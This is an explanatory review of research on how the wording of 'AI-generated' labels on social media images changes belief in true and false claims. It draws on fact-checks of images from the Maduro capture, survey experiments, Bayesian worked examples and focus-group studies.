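# How the wording of AI-generated content labels shapes public belief in true and false images

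## What AI labels say and what they are meant to do

An AI label is a visible notice that someone used artificial intelligence (AI) to make or change a piece of content. On social media, it is usually a few words near an image, such as "AI-generated" or "altered or synthetic". Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube now attach such labels, and the European Union, China and California have laws requiring disclosure. Researchers in psychology, political science and computing have been testing how readers interpret the wording and whether it changes what they believe.

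On 3 January 2026 American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Soon afterwards an image spread of soldiers in fatigues leading him away from an aircraft, one of them with "DEA", for the Drug Enforcement Administration, across the chest. One Facebook post of the image drew 14,000 shares, according to PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. An X user later wrote that he had created it with AI. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found Google's invisible AI watermark in some copies and pointed out that real footage of Maduro's arrival shows him among people in black jackets. If a platform had put the words "AI-generated" under a copy captioned "US forces have captured Maduro", the caption would still have been true.

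Someone used AI to make the image in that post, and the pictured scene did not take place, since the real arrival looked quite different. The caption's claim is still true, because US forces had captured Maduro. The label covers only the first of these three points, the use of AI. A reader who sees it and decides that the capture is a hoax is wrong, but understandably so, because the label is a good reason to distrust the picture and the post offered no other evidence. If the caption were changed to "First photo of Maduro in custody", the claim would be false, even with the same image and label.

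Veracity is whether a post's claim is true, regardless of how its image was made. Perceived authenticity is the extent to which a viewer thinks the image is a real record of an event. Researchers ask participants about the image in some studies and about the claim in others, and the same label can change the two answers by different amounts.

Posts fall into four kinds, depending on whether the image is AI-generated and whether the claim is true. Posts about the news from Venezuela included all four within days.

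| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-made image** | A photograph of federal agents escorting Maduro to a New York court | A 2003 photograph of Saddam Hussein's capture, passed off as Maduro's |
| **AI image** | A picture of Americans protesting in New York, where a protest did take place | A picture of Hugo Chávez's mausoleum in ruins, offered as proof that US forces had bombed it |

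Both human-made examples come from Chopra (2026), in *AI and outdated visuals fuel misinformation after Maduro capture*. The mausoleum was intact. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported in *How an information vacuum about Maduro's capture was filled with deepfakes* that someone had used AI to add the destruction to a real photograph from 2013. PolitiFact confirmed that a protest took place in Times Square on 3 January but still rated the protest picture "Pants on Fire" because it does not show that protest or any other real event. A hurried reader can mistake even a professional verdict on a picture for a verdict on the news.

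An "AI-generated" label makes people's beliefs about the mausoleum picture more accurate but may make their beliefs about the protest picture less accurate. Even a perfect system would not label the Saddam Hussein photograph, since nobody used AI to make it. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) therefore surveyed people on both AI-generated and human-made images, each with true and false claims. Had they tested only human-made images with true claims and AI images with false ones, they could not have told whether participants judged the claims better or simply took labeled posts as false and unlabeled posts as true.

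### Two aims and three kinds of label

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2023) distinguished two goals for labels in *Labeling AI-Generated Content*, a policy brief published at MIT. The "process-based" goal is to tell viewers how the content was made, whatever its subject or likely effect on them. The "impact-based" goal is to make the content less likely to deceive anyone, whether or not AI was used to make it. In later work, they replaced "impact" with "harm".

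The two goals can conflict over whether the same post should be labeled. If someone uses AI to remove strangers from the background of a family photo, the post needs a label under the process goal but not under the harm goal. A genuine photograph with an inaccurate caption needs one only under the harm goal.

A process label describes how the content was made, with words like "AI-generated" or "edited". A harm label warns that the content may deceive, with words like "misleading", "false" or "manipulated". "Manipulated" belongs with the harm labels because of how people interpret it, although it looks like a process word. A hybrid label both describes the process and warns of harm. For an experiment in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) created hybrids by joining a statement about AI or digital editing to a warning that the image "could mislead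 people". Meta has a process label ("AI Info"), a harm label ("High Risk") and a hybrid label ("High Risk AI"), according to *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

The first argument for process labels is that platforms can more easily establish how an image was made than whether a post is true. Whether an image is AI-generated is a technical fact that the file itself often records, but checking a post about a war may take days of reporting, and many people will reject the answer. In the 2023 brief, Wittenberg and colleagues add that audiences who distrust fact-checkers may accept a neutral statement about method, and that openness about provenance (where an image came from and how someone made it) may be valuable in itself. Lawmakers have another reason to focus on method, which Leibowicz (2024) considers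 wise in *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels*. Such rules avoid giving a few social media companies more control over judging content.

Leibowicz nonetheless finds "AI or not" a poor stand-in for "misleading or not", because a faked clip of a president might mislead with only one AI-generated word, such as a profanity. Germani and Spitale (2026) are harsher in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*. They argue that the visible label reduces a complex creative process to a misleading binary, gives no information about truthfulness, may stigmatise legitimate users of the tools, and encourages misplaced trust in unlabelled content. The Maduro picture shows that they are right about truthfulness. Their point about misplaced trust is a prediction about readers, and it resembles the implied truth effect in research on fact-checks, where people believe unlabelled claims more because other claims carry warnings.

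Harm labels directly target the deception that worries people. A platform can put one on the Saddam Hussein photograph without labeling the retouched family photo, but someone must first establish that the image is deceptive. Outside the United States, Meta leaves most of this work to independent fact-checkers, who may call sources, consult public data and authenticate images before rating a post, according to Meta's *How fact-checking works*. Software then adds the notice to identical and nearly identical copies, but generally not to other posts making a similar claim, because a small change in phrasing can make a false claim true.

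Such work is too slow for a crisis. The Oversight Board's case concerned an AI-generated video of wrecked buildings, supposedly in Haifa, that a Facebook page posted during the Israel-Iran war of June 2025. Six users reported it. Meta's software added it to the fact-checkers' queue the same day, but nobody reviewed it, and it got more than 700,000 views. The two "High Risk" labels depend on Meta's in-house policy teams. They looked at the video only after the Board had taken up the case, and decided that too much time had passed for a label to be relevant. Software can copy a verdict faster, but it makes its own mistakes. Meta (2024) acknowledged that in 2024 its software copied a fact-check label from a doctored photo to the real one because the two differed only subtly.

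Fact-checkers who have enough time can judge separately whether an image is authentic and whether the claim made with it is true. Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* applies "altered" to edited or synthetic media that could mislead, and "false" to a genuine image offered as proof of an unrelated event. An image that already carries a clear AI label is not rated "altered", but a fact-checker may still rate a separate claim in the same post. Full Fact rated the Maduro picture "altered" and said in the same article that US forces really had seized him.

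### How a label reaches an image

For process labels, platforms rely on self-disclosure, on signals embedded in the file and on automatic detection. All of them let images through.

Self-disclosure means the person posting declares the use of AI, typically by switching on a setting. This costs the platform almost nothing, but anyone who posts to deceive will leave the setting off, and honest users sometimes forget to switch it on.

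Embedded metadata is a record that the AI tool writes into the image file for the platform to read on upload. The best-known format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, and includes a cryptographic signature. A screenshot does not keep the record, platforms often strip it while processing an upload, and some tools never write one. Even an intact record has no effect unless the platform checks for it. IPTC, which maintains a widely used photo metadata standard, noted that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's own AI tool that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. An invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is part of the image content itself. Google designed SynthID to survive cropping and filters, but heavy editing can still destroy it. Full Fact found copies of the Maduro picture in which Google's search no longer detected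 the watermark.

Automatic detection needs no cooperation from anyone, because software searches the image itself for statistical traces that generators leave. The software gives a probability, so the platform has to choose a cut-off for applying the label. A higher cut-off lets more AI images pass unlabelled, while a lower one puts labels on more genuine photographs. At either setting, the software may miss images from a new generator whose traces it has not learned.

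*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) measured how often platforms label AI-generated content. In September 2026, the researchers made photorealistic images and videos with ten AI tools, posted them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and checked them after 24 hours. Of 59 uploads, 36 (61%) had received an automatic label. Fifteen of the 17 files contained readable AI signals, so most of the uploads that platforms missed had signals they could have detected. An earlier audit by Indicator found correct labels on only 169 of 516 posts. Labelling has probably improved since then, but the audit used different tools and platforms, so a firm comparison isn't possible. The 61% figure may well overstate how often platforms label deceptive content, because the researchers left the signals intact and a determined deceiver would remove them.

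### How researchers measure what a label does

Researchers mostly study labels with randomised survey experiments, in which chance decides who sees a label. They do this because labelled and unlabelled posts on a real platform differ in so many other ways that comparing them would reveal little about the label's effect.

The first experiment in the 2025 paper by Wittenberg and colleagues is a good model for testing whether labels change belief. In October 2023 they showed 3,223 Americans one social media post each, drawn from a set of 14. Every post contained an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already flagged as misleading. They randomly assigned each participant to see the post with no label or with one of four labels. Participants said how likely they were to share the post or respond to it, did an unrelated task as a distraction, and then rated on a five-point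 scale how much they believed the post's claim. Because assignment was random, the groups should be similar, on average, in age, politics and credulity. If the people who saw a label believed the claim less, by more than chance would explain, the label caused the difference.

Papers usually report that gap in standard deviations (SD). One SD is the typical spread of people's answers around the average, and using it lets readers compare results from five-point and hundred-point scales. If answers on a five-point belief scale have an SD of 1.2 points, an effect of −0.1 SD is a fall of 0.12 points, equivalent to 12 in every 100 viewers moving down one point and the rest not changing their answers. An effect of −0.3 SD is a fall of 0.36 points, equivalent to 36 in every 100 viewers moving down one point.

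Effects measured in standard deviations (SD) can also be expressed as percentiles. If belief among people who saw no label follows a bell curve, the average person in that group is at the 50th percentile, with lower percentiles meaning less belief. A label with an effect of −0.1 SD moves the average viewer to about the 46th percentile of that group, and one with an effect of −0.3 SD to about the 38th. A shift of 0.1 SD is too small to notice in one person. A shift of 0.3 SD matters across a large audience, but the labelled and unlabelled groups still overlap heavily. Most papers also report a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. If that range includes zero, the label may have had no effect.

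People answering a survey look at posts more patiently than people scrolling through a feed, yet some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants still said they had missed the label at first glance. Participants also reported only their intentions to share, which may not match what they do. A 0.3 SD fall in belief is desirable only if the claim is false, and because this experiment used only misleading images, it could not show whether labels also reduce belief in true claims. Researchers need to include true claims to measure discernment, the ability to believe true claims more than false ones.

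## What a reader can infer from a label and from its absence

An experiment can show that a label changes belief without showing whether the change is a mistake. If false claims are more common among labelled posts than unlabelled ones, a reader who doubts labelled posts slightly more is reasoning well. Judging whether a change in belief is justified requires knowing how strongly a label, or its absence, indicates whether a claim is true.

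Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives the answer. Start with the share of all claims that are false. Multiply it by the share of false claims that carry a label, then divide by the share of all claims that carry one. The result is the probability that a labelled claim is false. In symbols, with the upright bar read as "given":

P(false | label) = P(label | false) × P(false) ÷ P(label)

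A label is evidence that a claim is false only if false claims get labels more often than true ones do. If both get them equally often, the label should not change how much a reader believes the claim.

### A feed of 1,000 posts

In a hypothetical feed of 1,000 posts, 300 have AI images and 700 have photographs. Of the posts with AI images, 120 make false claims, as do 140 of those with photographs, so 260 posts, or 26%, make false claims. The platform's software labels 60% of the AI images, misses the rest at random and never labels a photograph.

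| | Posts | False claims | AI images |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labelled** | 180 | 72 (40%) | 180 (100%) |
| **Unlabelled** | 820 | 188 (22.9%) | 120 (14.6%) |
| **Whole feed** | 1,000 | 260 (26%) | 300 (30%) |

The software labels 72 of the 260 false claims (27.7%) and 18% of all posts, so the rule gives 0.277 × 0.26 ÷ 0.18, which is the 40% in the table.

A missing label roughly halves the probability that an image in this feed is AI-generated, from 30% to 14.6%, but lowers the probability of a false claim only from 26% to 22.9%. It is therefore good evidence about where an image came from but weak evidence about whether the claim is true, because more than half of the false claims come with photographs, which the software never labels. Even if the software labelled every AI-generated image, 20% of unlabelled posts would still make false claims.

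Readers usually know something about a claim already, and they should combine the label with that knowledge. In this feed, false claims are about 1.9 times as likely as true ones to carry a label. If the same ratio holds for widely reported news, someone who was 95% sure that US forces had captured Maduro should still be about 91% sure after seeing "AI-generated" under the picture.

The false-claim rates of labelled and unlabelled posts must also average out to the overall rate. Each labelled post is 14 points more likely to make a false claim than the average post, so each of the far more numerous unlabelled posts must be about three points less likely. Readers are therefore right to believe unlabelled posts somewhat more, and a study that detects this extra belief has not yet shown that they are making a mistake. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, labelled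 three of twelve images and found that belief in the unlabelled images rose about one-fifth as much as belief in the labelled ones fell. If the two changes had balanced exactly, the rise would have been about one-third as large as the drop.

In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) derived a similar result for fact-checkers' warnings on headlines. The reader in their model starts with some belief in a headline and estimates how likely fact-checkers are to have examined it and how often they are wrong. Whatever those values are, a warning lowers the reader's belief and a missing warning raises it.

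Suppose fact-checkers examine 200 random posts from the invented feed of 1,000, make no errors and put a warning on the 52 that are false. Of the 948 posts without a warning, 21.9% make false claims, down from 26%, because 148 of them have been checked and found true. If the fact-checkers also mark those 148 as "verified", the remaining 800 posts are all unchecked, and 26% of them make false claims. The model of Pennycook and colleagues likewise predicts that "verified" tags remove the effect. Of their participants who had seen only warnings, 21.5% said they took untagged headlines to have been checked and verified. This is a much stronger inference than the one in the model, where a missing warning means only that a headline may have passed a check.

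The equivalent remedy for images is to label photographs too. Höltervennhoff and colleagues point to YouTube's "Captured with a camera" notice, which appears when a video's metadata confirms its origin. If such a notice appeared on 60% of the photographs in the feed, the 400 posts with neither that notice nor an AI label would have the same shares of AI images and false claims as the whole feed.

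### When the person posting decides

Labels that depend on self-disclosure probably do not miss AI images at random, because people who mean to deceive will seldom declare their use of AI. Suppose that people posting AI images label 80% of those with true claims but only 20% of those with false claims. They label 168 posts, of which 24 make false claims. The claim is then false in 14.3% of labelled posts and 28.4% of unlabelled posts, so a label is evidence that the claim is true.

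The inference about provenance hardly changes, since AI images make up 15.9% of the unlabelled posts. But 96 of the 132 unlabelled AI images (73%) come with false claims. In this feed, a reader who recognises an unlabelled AI image has much more reason to doubt the accompanying claim than if the image were labelled.

*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) uses signalling theory to classify self-declared labels as "conventional" signals, which are reliable only as far as other people enforce honest use. They differ from "handicap" signals, which can demand so much of the sender that deception is a losing strategy. In the formal model in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026), a creator who discloses AI use accepts that viewers will value the content less. A creator who conceals it avoids that loss unless the platform's imperfect detector catches them, in which case they face a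 penalty and a loss of trust. Creators therefore do better by concealing AI use when detection is weak enough. The model deals with quality and earnings, so it does not establish that people who post false claims conceal more. It is still reasonable to guess that they do, because a deceptive post often works only if viewers take the image for a photograph.

Wu and colleagues also find that a profit-seeking platform's best policy changes as AI improves, from strict deterrence to partial screening and eventually to deregulation. If platforms behave this way, the same label will be stronger evidence in some years than in others.

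Readers seldom know whether a label came from software or from the person posting. A reader who thinks the two hypothetical arrangements are equally likely should estimate a 27.6% chance that a labelled claim is false, barely above the 26% for the whole feed. The label should therefore change that reader's view of the image but have almost no effect on their view of the claim.

### Calibrated trust

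Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, observed that people rely on trust when a machine is too complex to understand completely. They call trust "calibrated" when it matches what the system can do. This idea applies both to trust in labeled content and to trust in the label itself.

Readers' trust is calibrated when their confidence in claims roughly matches how often those claims are true. With random labelling, a calibrated reader who knows nothing else about a claim would have 60% confidence in it if it is labelled and 77% if it is not. With self-disclosure, the figures are 86% and 72%. The right response to the words "AI-generated" therefore depends on how labels are assigned.

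To know how far to trust the label, a reader needs to know how likely an image is to be AI-generated when it has a label and when it doesn't. In the first version of the feed, a reader should be certain that a labelled image is AI-generated and 85% confident that an unlabelled one is a photograph. Where AI images are rare, even a low rate of mistaken labels would make a label much less reliable. If 30 images in 1,000 were AI-generated and the software also labelled 2% of photographs, it would apply about 18 correct labels and 19 wrong ones.

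A reader may not be able to spot an incorrect label by looking at the image. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded 30 people's brain activity as they looked at real and AI-generated faces with correct, incorrect or no labels. The responses differed with the label but showed no clear difference between real and generated faces. The researchers conclude that viewers have little basis for rejecting an inaccurate label. Their choice of faces complicates this conclusion, because they had picked AI faces that online raters consistently recognised as artificial.

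Readers of this feed would be less accurate if they took every label to mean that a claim is false. Someone who must call each claim true or false, knowing only whether it is labelled, does best by calling them all true, which is right 740 times in 1,000. Calling every labelled claim false and every other claim true is right 704 times with random labelling and 620 times with self-disclosure. This second approach is more accurate only when more than half of labelled claims are false, as could happen during a crisis that attracts fabricated pictures.

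### Rival accounts of what readers do

People scrolling through a feed do not work out probabilities. A source label, as Mitrevska and colleagues put it, gives the viewer a category and no evidence about the image itself, and the category brings to mind whatever the viewer already believes about machines. Researchers disagree about how this affects belief in the post's claim. The table gives each account's prediction for a feed where every AI image has a label and no photograph does, compared with a feed without labels. The first row gives the prediction for the careful reader from the random-labelling example.

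| How readers take the label | AI image, true claim | AI image, false claim | Photograph, true claim | Photograph, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **As evidence, using Bayes' rule** | Falls somewhat | Falls somewhat | Rises slightly | Rises slightly |
| **As a generic caution** | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| **As a verdict of falsehood** | Falls | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| **As a prompt to think about truth** | Rises | Falls | Rises | Falls |
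| **As a trigger for dislike of AI** | Falls | Falls | No change | No change |
| **As a distraction from ordinary deception** | Unclear | Falls | Little change | Rises |

Every account predicts that belief will fall when an AI image accompanies a false claim. An experiment that uses only misleading AI images, like the 2025 study by Wittenberg and colleagues, can therefore measure how much belief falls but cannot show which account explains why.

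Research on video supports the generic-caution account. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite two studies in which warnings about deepfakes made viewers more sceptical of both real and fake videos, because viewers could not reliably tell them apart. This kind of caution lowers belief in true claims as well as false ones.

Platforms would most like labels to prompt people to think about truth, since belief would then become more accurate. Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested two versions of this idea. In one, labels in a feed make people examine every post more carefully. In the other, people examine only the labelled posts, so their judgements about photographs stay the same. The researchers compared both with the verdict reading, which they call the "rely-on-label" hypothesis, and their results mostly fitted that hypothesis. They suggest that people who spend only a few seconds on a post use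 the label as a shortcut.

Dislike of AI could cause the same drop for labelled posts even if readers infer nothing about truth. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust. It also describes a study in which 565 people rated identical paintings less beautiful and meaningful when the description credited the paintings to AI. In an experiment with 2,870 British adults, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) found that people who believed a news image was AI-generated rated the outlet's quality about 10 percentage points lower, even when the image was a real photograph. The researchers randomly assigned the images but not people's beliefs about them, so some of that gap may come from people who already distrusted the outlet.

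Dislike of AI does not fully explain why people trust labeled content less. In an experiment with Airbnb profiles that Mitrevska and colleagues describe, crediting a profile to AI lowered trust only when participants thought they were looking at a mixture of AI and human profiles. People who simply disliked AI would have trusted those profiles less whether or not they thought the set was mixed. Höltervennhoff and colleagues offer another possibility, that people see no good reason for a real news story to have an AI image. Readers who reason this way infer from the label that the story may be false, which is sometimes a fair inference.

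They also proposed the distraction account, in which labels draw attention to AI and make people less watchful for old photographs with new captions. Like the verdict reading, it predicts more belief in false claims with photographs. True claims with photographs best distinguish the two, because the verdict reading predicts more belief in those claims too, while the distraction account predicts little change.

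The verdict reading is also hard to tell apart from sound reasoning, because both move belief in the same directions in the table. They differ only in how much belief changes, and to judge whether a change is the right size, we need to know how common false claims are among labelled and unlabelled posts. If an experiment makes half the labelled posts and half the unlabelled posts false, the label is no evidence of whether a post is true. Participants who respond to it are wrong about that set of posts, though they may be applying a rule that works reasonably well in their own feeds.

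A label might also change beliefs about the image without changing belief in the claim. *It Works When It Works* reports this result for political images. However, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which had 11,044 participants, found that labels lowered belief even in true claims.

### The argument for a duty to label

Fisher (2024), in *Something AI Should Tell You*, argues that social media platforms should enforce a duty to label AI-generated content. Part of the argument concerns how people come to believe truths and avoid falsehoods. A camera responds to light from a real scene and an image generator does not, so AI images are more likely than photographs to show things that never happened. Realistic AI images of such things are also more convincing than drawings of them, because people trust photographs more than drawings and extend that trust to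 images that look like photographs.

Labels would let people direct their doubt at the riskiest images. Fisher thinks doubting everything would be worse, because people would miss true information and liars could dismiss genuine photographs as fakes. This argument applies only to images that a sensible viewer might take for real. So a picture of the former prime minister Liz Truss in a lettuce suit needs a label but a lettuce with her face does not, although platforms may find it easier to label both.

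The other part of the argument is that labels help people avoid mistakenly giving machine output the regard they give human expression. People value a painting partly as the work of a human mind, and they owe a person's opinion a respect that they do not owe a bot's output.

An image's origin never settles whether a claim posted with it is true, but it can be evidence if false claims are more common with AI images than with photographs. Germani and Spitale's objection that a label gives no information about truthfulness is therefore only partly right. False claims are more common with AI images in the invented feed, but neither paper measures whether the same is true in real feeds. Fisher's premise is about what an image depicts, and it gives much less reason to doubt the claim posted with the image.

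Fisher's argument about cameras and generators does not depend on how people read labels, but the step from it to a duty to label does. Labels direct doubt well only if people apply that doubt to the picture and do not take a missing label as a sign that a picture is genuine. Readers who take a label to mean that what the picture shows is false will give up true beliefs, and when creators label their own images, these readers will often adjust their beliefs in the wrong direction. Fisher accepts that people may trust labels more or less than their reliability warrants, and that evidence about how people respond will help decide whether the argument still justifies labelling.

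The expressive argument depends only on people understanding how an image was made, so it can hold even when they misjudge whether the image is true. But it offers less support for labelling news images. Fisher concedes that the argument from art is weak and covers only a small part of what people see online. The free-speech argument no longer applies when a person adopts AI output as their own expression, for example by posting a generated picture to make a point. The case for labelling misleading news images therefore rests mainly on the epistemic argument, which depends on how readers interpret the label's wording.

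## Surveys and focus groups on what the terms mean

In 2023, Ziv Epstein, Cathy Fang, Antonio Arechar and David Rand asked more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China how they interpreted the wording of labels. They reported the results in a working paper, *What label should be applied to content produced by generative AI?* Eastwood described the study's design and results in *How should AI-generated content be labeled?*, written for MIT's business school, where Rand was a professor.

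The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of nine terms. Participants then read descriptions of 20 types of content and said whether the term applied to each. Because they saw only one term, they couldn't work out what "manipulated" meant by comparing it with "AI generated". They had to rely on what the term already meant to them, as people do when they see a label in a feed.

| What people associated the term with | Terms |
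|---|---|
| **Content made using AI** | "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool", "AI manipulated" |
| **Potentially misleading content, whether or not AI was involved** | "deepfake", "manipulated" |
| **Neither of these, at least not closely** | "synthetic", "edited", "not real" |
| **Different things in different languages** | "artificial" |

The pattern was similar across age, gender, education, digital literacy and familiarity with AI.

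Specialists favour the word "synthetic", and YouTube's label uses it in the phrase "altered or synthetic". Its weak connection with AI is less surprising given what else it could describe. When Rijsbosch and colleagues had people classify social media posts, they needed separate categories for generative AI, 3D rendering (such as video game footage and flight simulations), and graphic design. A viewer could fairly call any of these synthetic, or "not real". "Edited" is even broader because it also covers a cropped holiday photo.

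For anyone writing a label, the most useful result is probably that participants understood "manipulated" and "AI manipulated" differently. They took "manipulated" to suggest that someone wanted to mislead them, but applied "AI manipulated" mainly according to how the content was made. On the picture of Hugo Chávez's ruined mausoleum, readers would therefore take "manipulated" as a warning of deception and "AI manipulated" mostly as information about the tool used to make the picture.

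People seem to read "AI manipulated" as describing only how an image was made, although the wording could also suggest that the image is misleading. A platform that wants to convey both should add a separate warning, as Wittenberg and colleagues did with the statement that an image "could mislead people". A platform that only wants to report the method should avoid using "manipulated" without "AI", because readers will take it as an accusation.

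TikTok (2023) said that Rand's work had helped guide the design of the "AI-generated" label it was about to test. TikTok planned to put this label on anything it detected as "edited or created with AI", so the same words could appear on an invented scene and on a real photograph with a retouched sky. Readers would know that AI was involved, but not how much of the picture it had made.

### From content to term, and from term to content

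The nine-term study measured which content people thought each term fits. Participants did not judge labelled images, so the results cannot show whether any term makes people believe an image less or doubt the claim posted with it. Even if "deepfake" is the clearest warning of the nine, it may have little effect on someone who wants the claim to be true.

The study also reversed the task that readers face. Participants read a description of some content and decided whether the term suited it, whereas someone scrolling through a feed sees the term and has to guess about the content. Two people might agree that "AI generated" applies to every AI image, harmless or not, while one thinks that most AI images online are hoaxes and the other thinks that most are jokes and adverts. They would give the same answers in the study, but the label would alarm only the first if it appeared under a news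 picture. Better wording could not remove this difference, because it would come from their beliefs about AI images in general.

The answers are also three years old, and AI tools have become much more familiar since then. *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries and found that the share who had ever used a generative AI system rose from 40% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Familiarity with AI made little difference to the answers in 2023, so people may well still sort the terms in broadly the same way. But that comparison was between people at a single time, so it doesn't rule out a later change in what a word means to everyone. The meaning of "deepfake" seems the most likely to have changed, after several years of news reports about scams and sexual imagery.

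### The same word in another language

Chinese speakers in the study associated "artificial" with human involvement, according to Eastwood, whereas in English, Portuguese and Spanish the word suggests automation. The usual Chinese equivalent, *rengong*, combines the characters for "person" and "work". It appears in the Chinese name for artificial intelligence, but also in customer service menus as the option to speak to a human. A Chinese reader could therefore take a label that uses this word without mentioning intelligence to mean almost the reverse of what was intended.

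Rand concluded that platforms need to test labels in each country. His own study used only four languages, fewer than its list of countries suggests. These were evidently Chinese, English, Portuguese and Spanish, so the Indian participants must have answered in English. Their answers provide little evidence of how a Hindi or Tamil label would work, or of how Indians who do not read English would understand labels.

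The sample for each term is also small. Dividing the 5,100 participants among nine terms leaves about 570 people per term, or about 113 per term in each country if the countries contributed equally. With 113 people, an estimate that half would apply a term to a particular kind of content has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Samples of this size can reveal a reversal like the one for "artificial", but could easily miss a subtler difference between, say, Mexican and Brazilian readers.

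The European Union's AI Office has been asking researchers how to word notices that the public will understand (Helberger, Miotto and Cools, 2026, *Understanding AI transparency*). But the nine-term study covered only three of the EU's 24 official languages, and none of its participants lived in Europe.

### What focus groups wanted from labels

Höltervennhoff and colleagues held five online focus groups between December 2024 and February 2025 to learn the reasoning behind people's reactions. There were 18 participants, 12 from the EU and six from the United States. The discussions were in English and lasted 74 minutes on average. The researchers showed harmless images as well as misleading ones so that participants would not assume labels are only for misinformation. Two researchers coded each discussion independently and then resolved their disagreements.

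The focus groups had only 18 participants, too few to show how common an opinion is. The sample was also unusual, with only two people over 50 and 16 who scored in the highest of three bands on a scale of attitudes towards AI. Focus groups are better for learning the reasons people give and the misunderstandings they share.

Between 10 and 13 of the participants liked the idea of AI labels, often with a less media-savvy relative in mind. One said of labels, "So you don't have to question yourself whether something is real or not". A process label is unlikely to always meet that expectation. For example, it would not appear on the old photograph of Saddam Hussein's capture.

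Nine participants said they would see content more negatively if it had an AI label. The group was well disposed towards AI, so a general dislike of the technology does not easily explain this. Some of the reasons concerned honesty and fairness, such as that people might feel misled by the image or would rather support human artists. Participants expected disclosure to hurt in news and advertising, but thought it could even help a humorous picture. People could react in all these ways without thinking that the claim in the post is false. The same team tested belief in claims separately, in a survey experiment with 1,354 people.

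The larger survey by Simon and colleagues suggests that the unease about news is widespread. Only 26% of respondents were comfortable with newsrooms using AI to create a realistic image when no photograph exists, compared with 55% for correcting spelling and grammar. An "AI-generated" label under a news picture therefore discloses a practice that most respondents were not comfortable with, even when the story is accurate.

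#### Lightly edited images

The groups found it hard to say which images should have a label. One participant did not care whether images of dogs, pies and cars were labeled but wanted labels on images of politicians and global events. Others pointed out that some images upset only a small group of people, and nobody could say where the cutoff should be. In the end, most participants preferred to label every AI-generated image.

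Participants also disagreed about edited images. A few thought that background enhancements and filters needed no label, because people have used ordinary filters for years without one. Somewhat more, between six and nine, wanted a label on every edit that involved AI, because even a subtle change can alter what an image means and nobody can measure when it has. This disagreement resembles the conflict between the process and harm goals.

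Some participants suggested separate wording, such as "enhanced with AI" or "edited with AI", although one wondered whether this would make the system too complicated. Ofcom's *Deepfake Defences 2* (2025), a discussion paper by the British communications regulator, drew on a user survey and interviews as well as expert opinion. Ofcom's *How can tech firms help users spot deepfakes?* (2025) lists lessons from that paper, including that labels should specify how AI was used, not only whether it was. In the nine-term study, "edited" alone was not closely associated with AI, so a label for partial changes probably needs to include "AI". Readers might still not notice the difference between "edited with AI" and "generated with AI", because "AI manipulated" and "AI generated" fell into the same group.

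#### Distrust of whoever applies the label

Nine of the 18 participants worried about the power labelling would give a platform or an authority, and suspected that companies would use it to push their own agenda. This concern came up so often that, after the second group, Höltervennhoff and colleagues added a question about who should be responsible. Participants named platforms, community notes, central organisations, AI companies and the people posting, with no clear favourite. Some wanted a law because they did not trust voluntary commitments.

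Participants also had doubts about the methods of labelling. They considered self-disclosure the least reliable because users can lie. They doubted automatic detection partly because they had seen ChatGPT make mistakes, and partly because whoever trains the detector can influence what it flags. Many preferred embedded metadata, mostly because they trusted the alternatives less, although some were surprised at how easily it can be removed.

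In another set of focus groups, with 14 people, Jung, Hua and colleagues (2025) found the opposite view of self-disclosure. Participants in their study, *AI-Generated or AI-Modified?*, preferred labels from the person posting to labels from the platform. The different settings may explain much of the disagreement. Jung and colleagues asked about social media posts in general, where a creator's own label can seem like a courtesy. Höltervennhoff and colleagues had raised misinformation and explained the weaknesses of each method before asking participants to judge them. The same people may reasonably hold both views, wanting illustrators to label their own work but not relying on propagandists to do so.

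Participants in the study by Jung and colleagues also inferred things that the labels didn't state. Some thought that AI-labelled posts were more trendy, and some took them for advertisements. Others assumed that the content was fake, although this depended on the type of content and the account. These interpretations came from people's ideas about how social media algorithms work, so a platform's reputation may affect how people interpret a label as much as the label's wording does.

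#### Expectations about errors

Before hearing how labelling works, many participants in the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues guessed that platforms use detection software, while only a few mentioned metadata. Someone who believes that software checks every upload will take a missing label to mean that the image passed the check, when in many cases there was no check. A few participants said they would lose trust especially fast if an "obvious" AI image had no label, which makes sense only if the software can detect the images that look obviously AI-generated to people.

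Half of the participants worried more about unlabelled AI images than about human-made images wrongly labelled as AI. A few had not realised that human-made images could be mislabelled. Others thought that people would notice the mistake by using common knowledge or other pictures of the same event. That may be true of a famous event with many photographers, but Mitrevska and colleagues found little sign that viewers could tell real faces from generated ones by looking. One focus group saw a more serious danger, that false AI labels on historical photographs could lead people to question the Holocaust or the attacks of 11 September 2001.

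Many participants said that seeing errors would reduce their confidence in labels, but the groups still favoured labels after discussing the problems for more than an hour.

### Whether people notice and understand labels

Most people have had few chances to learn what the labels mean. Ofcom reported in July 2025 that 85% of British adults supported AI labels on online platforms but only 34% had ever seen one, so at least half of all adults support labels they do not recall seeing. They support the idea of labels but may feel differently about the ones platforms actually use.

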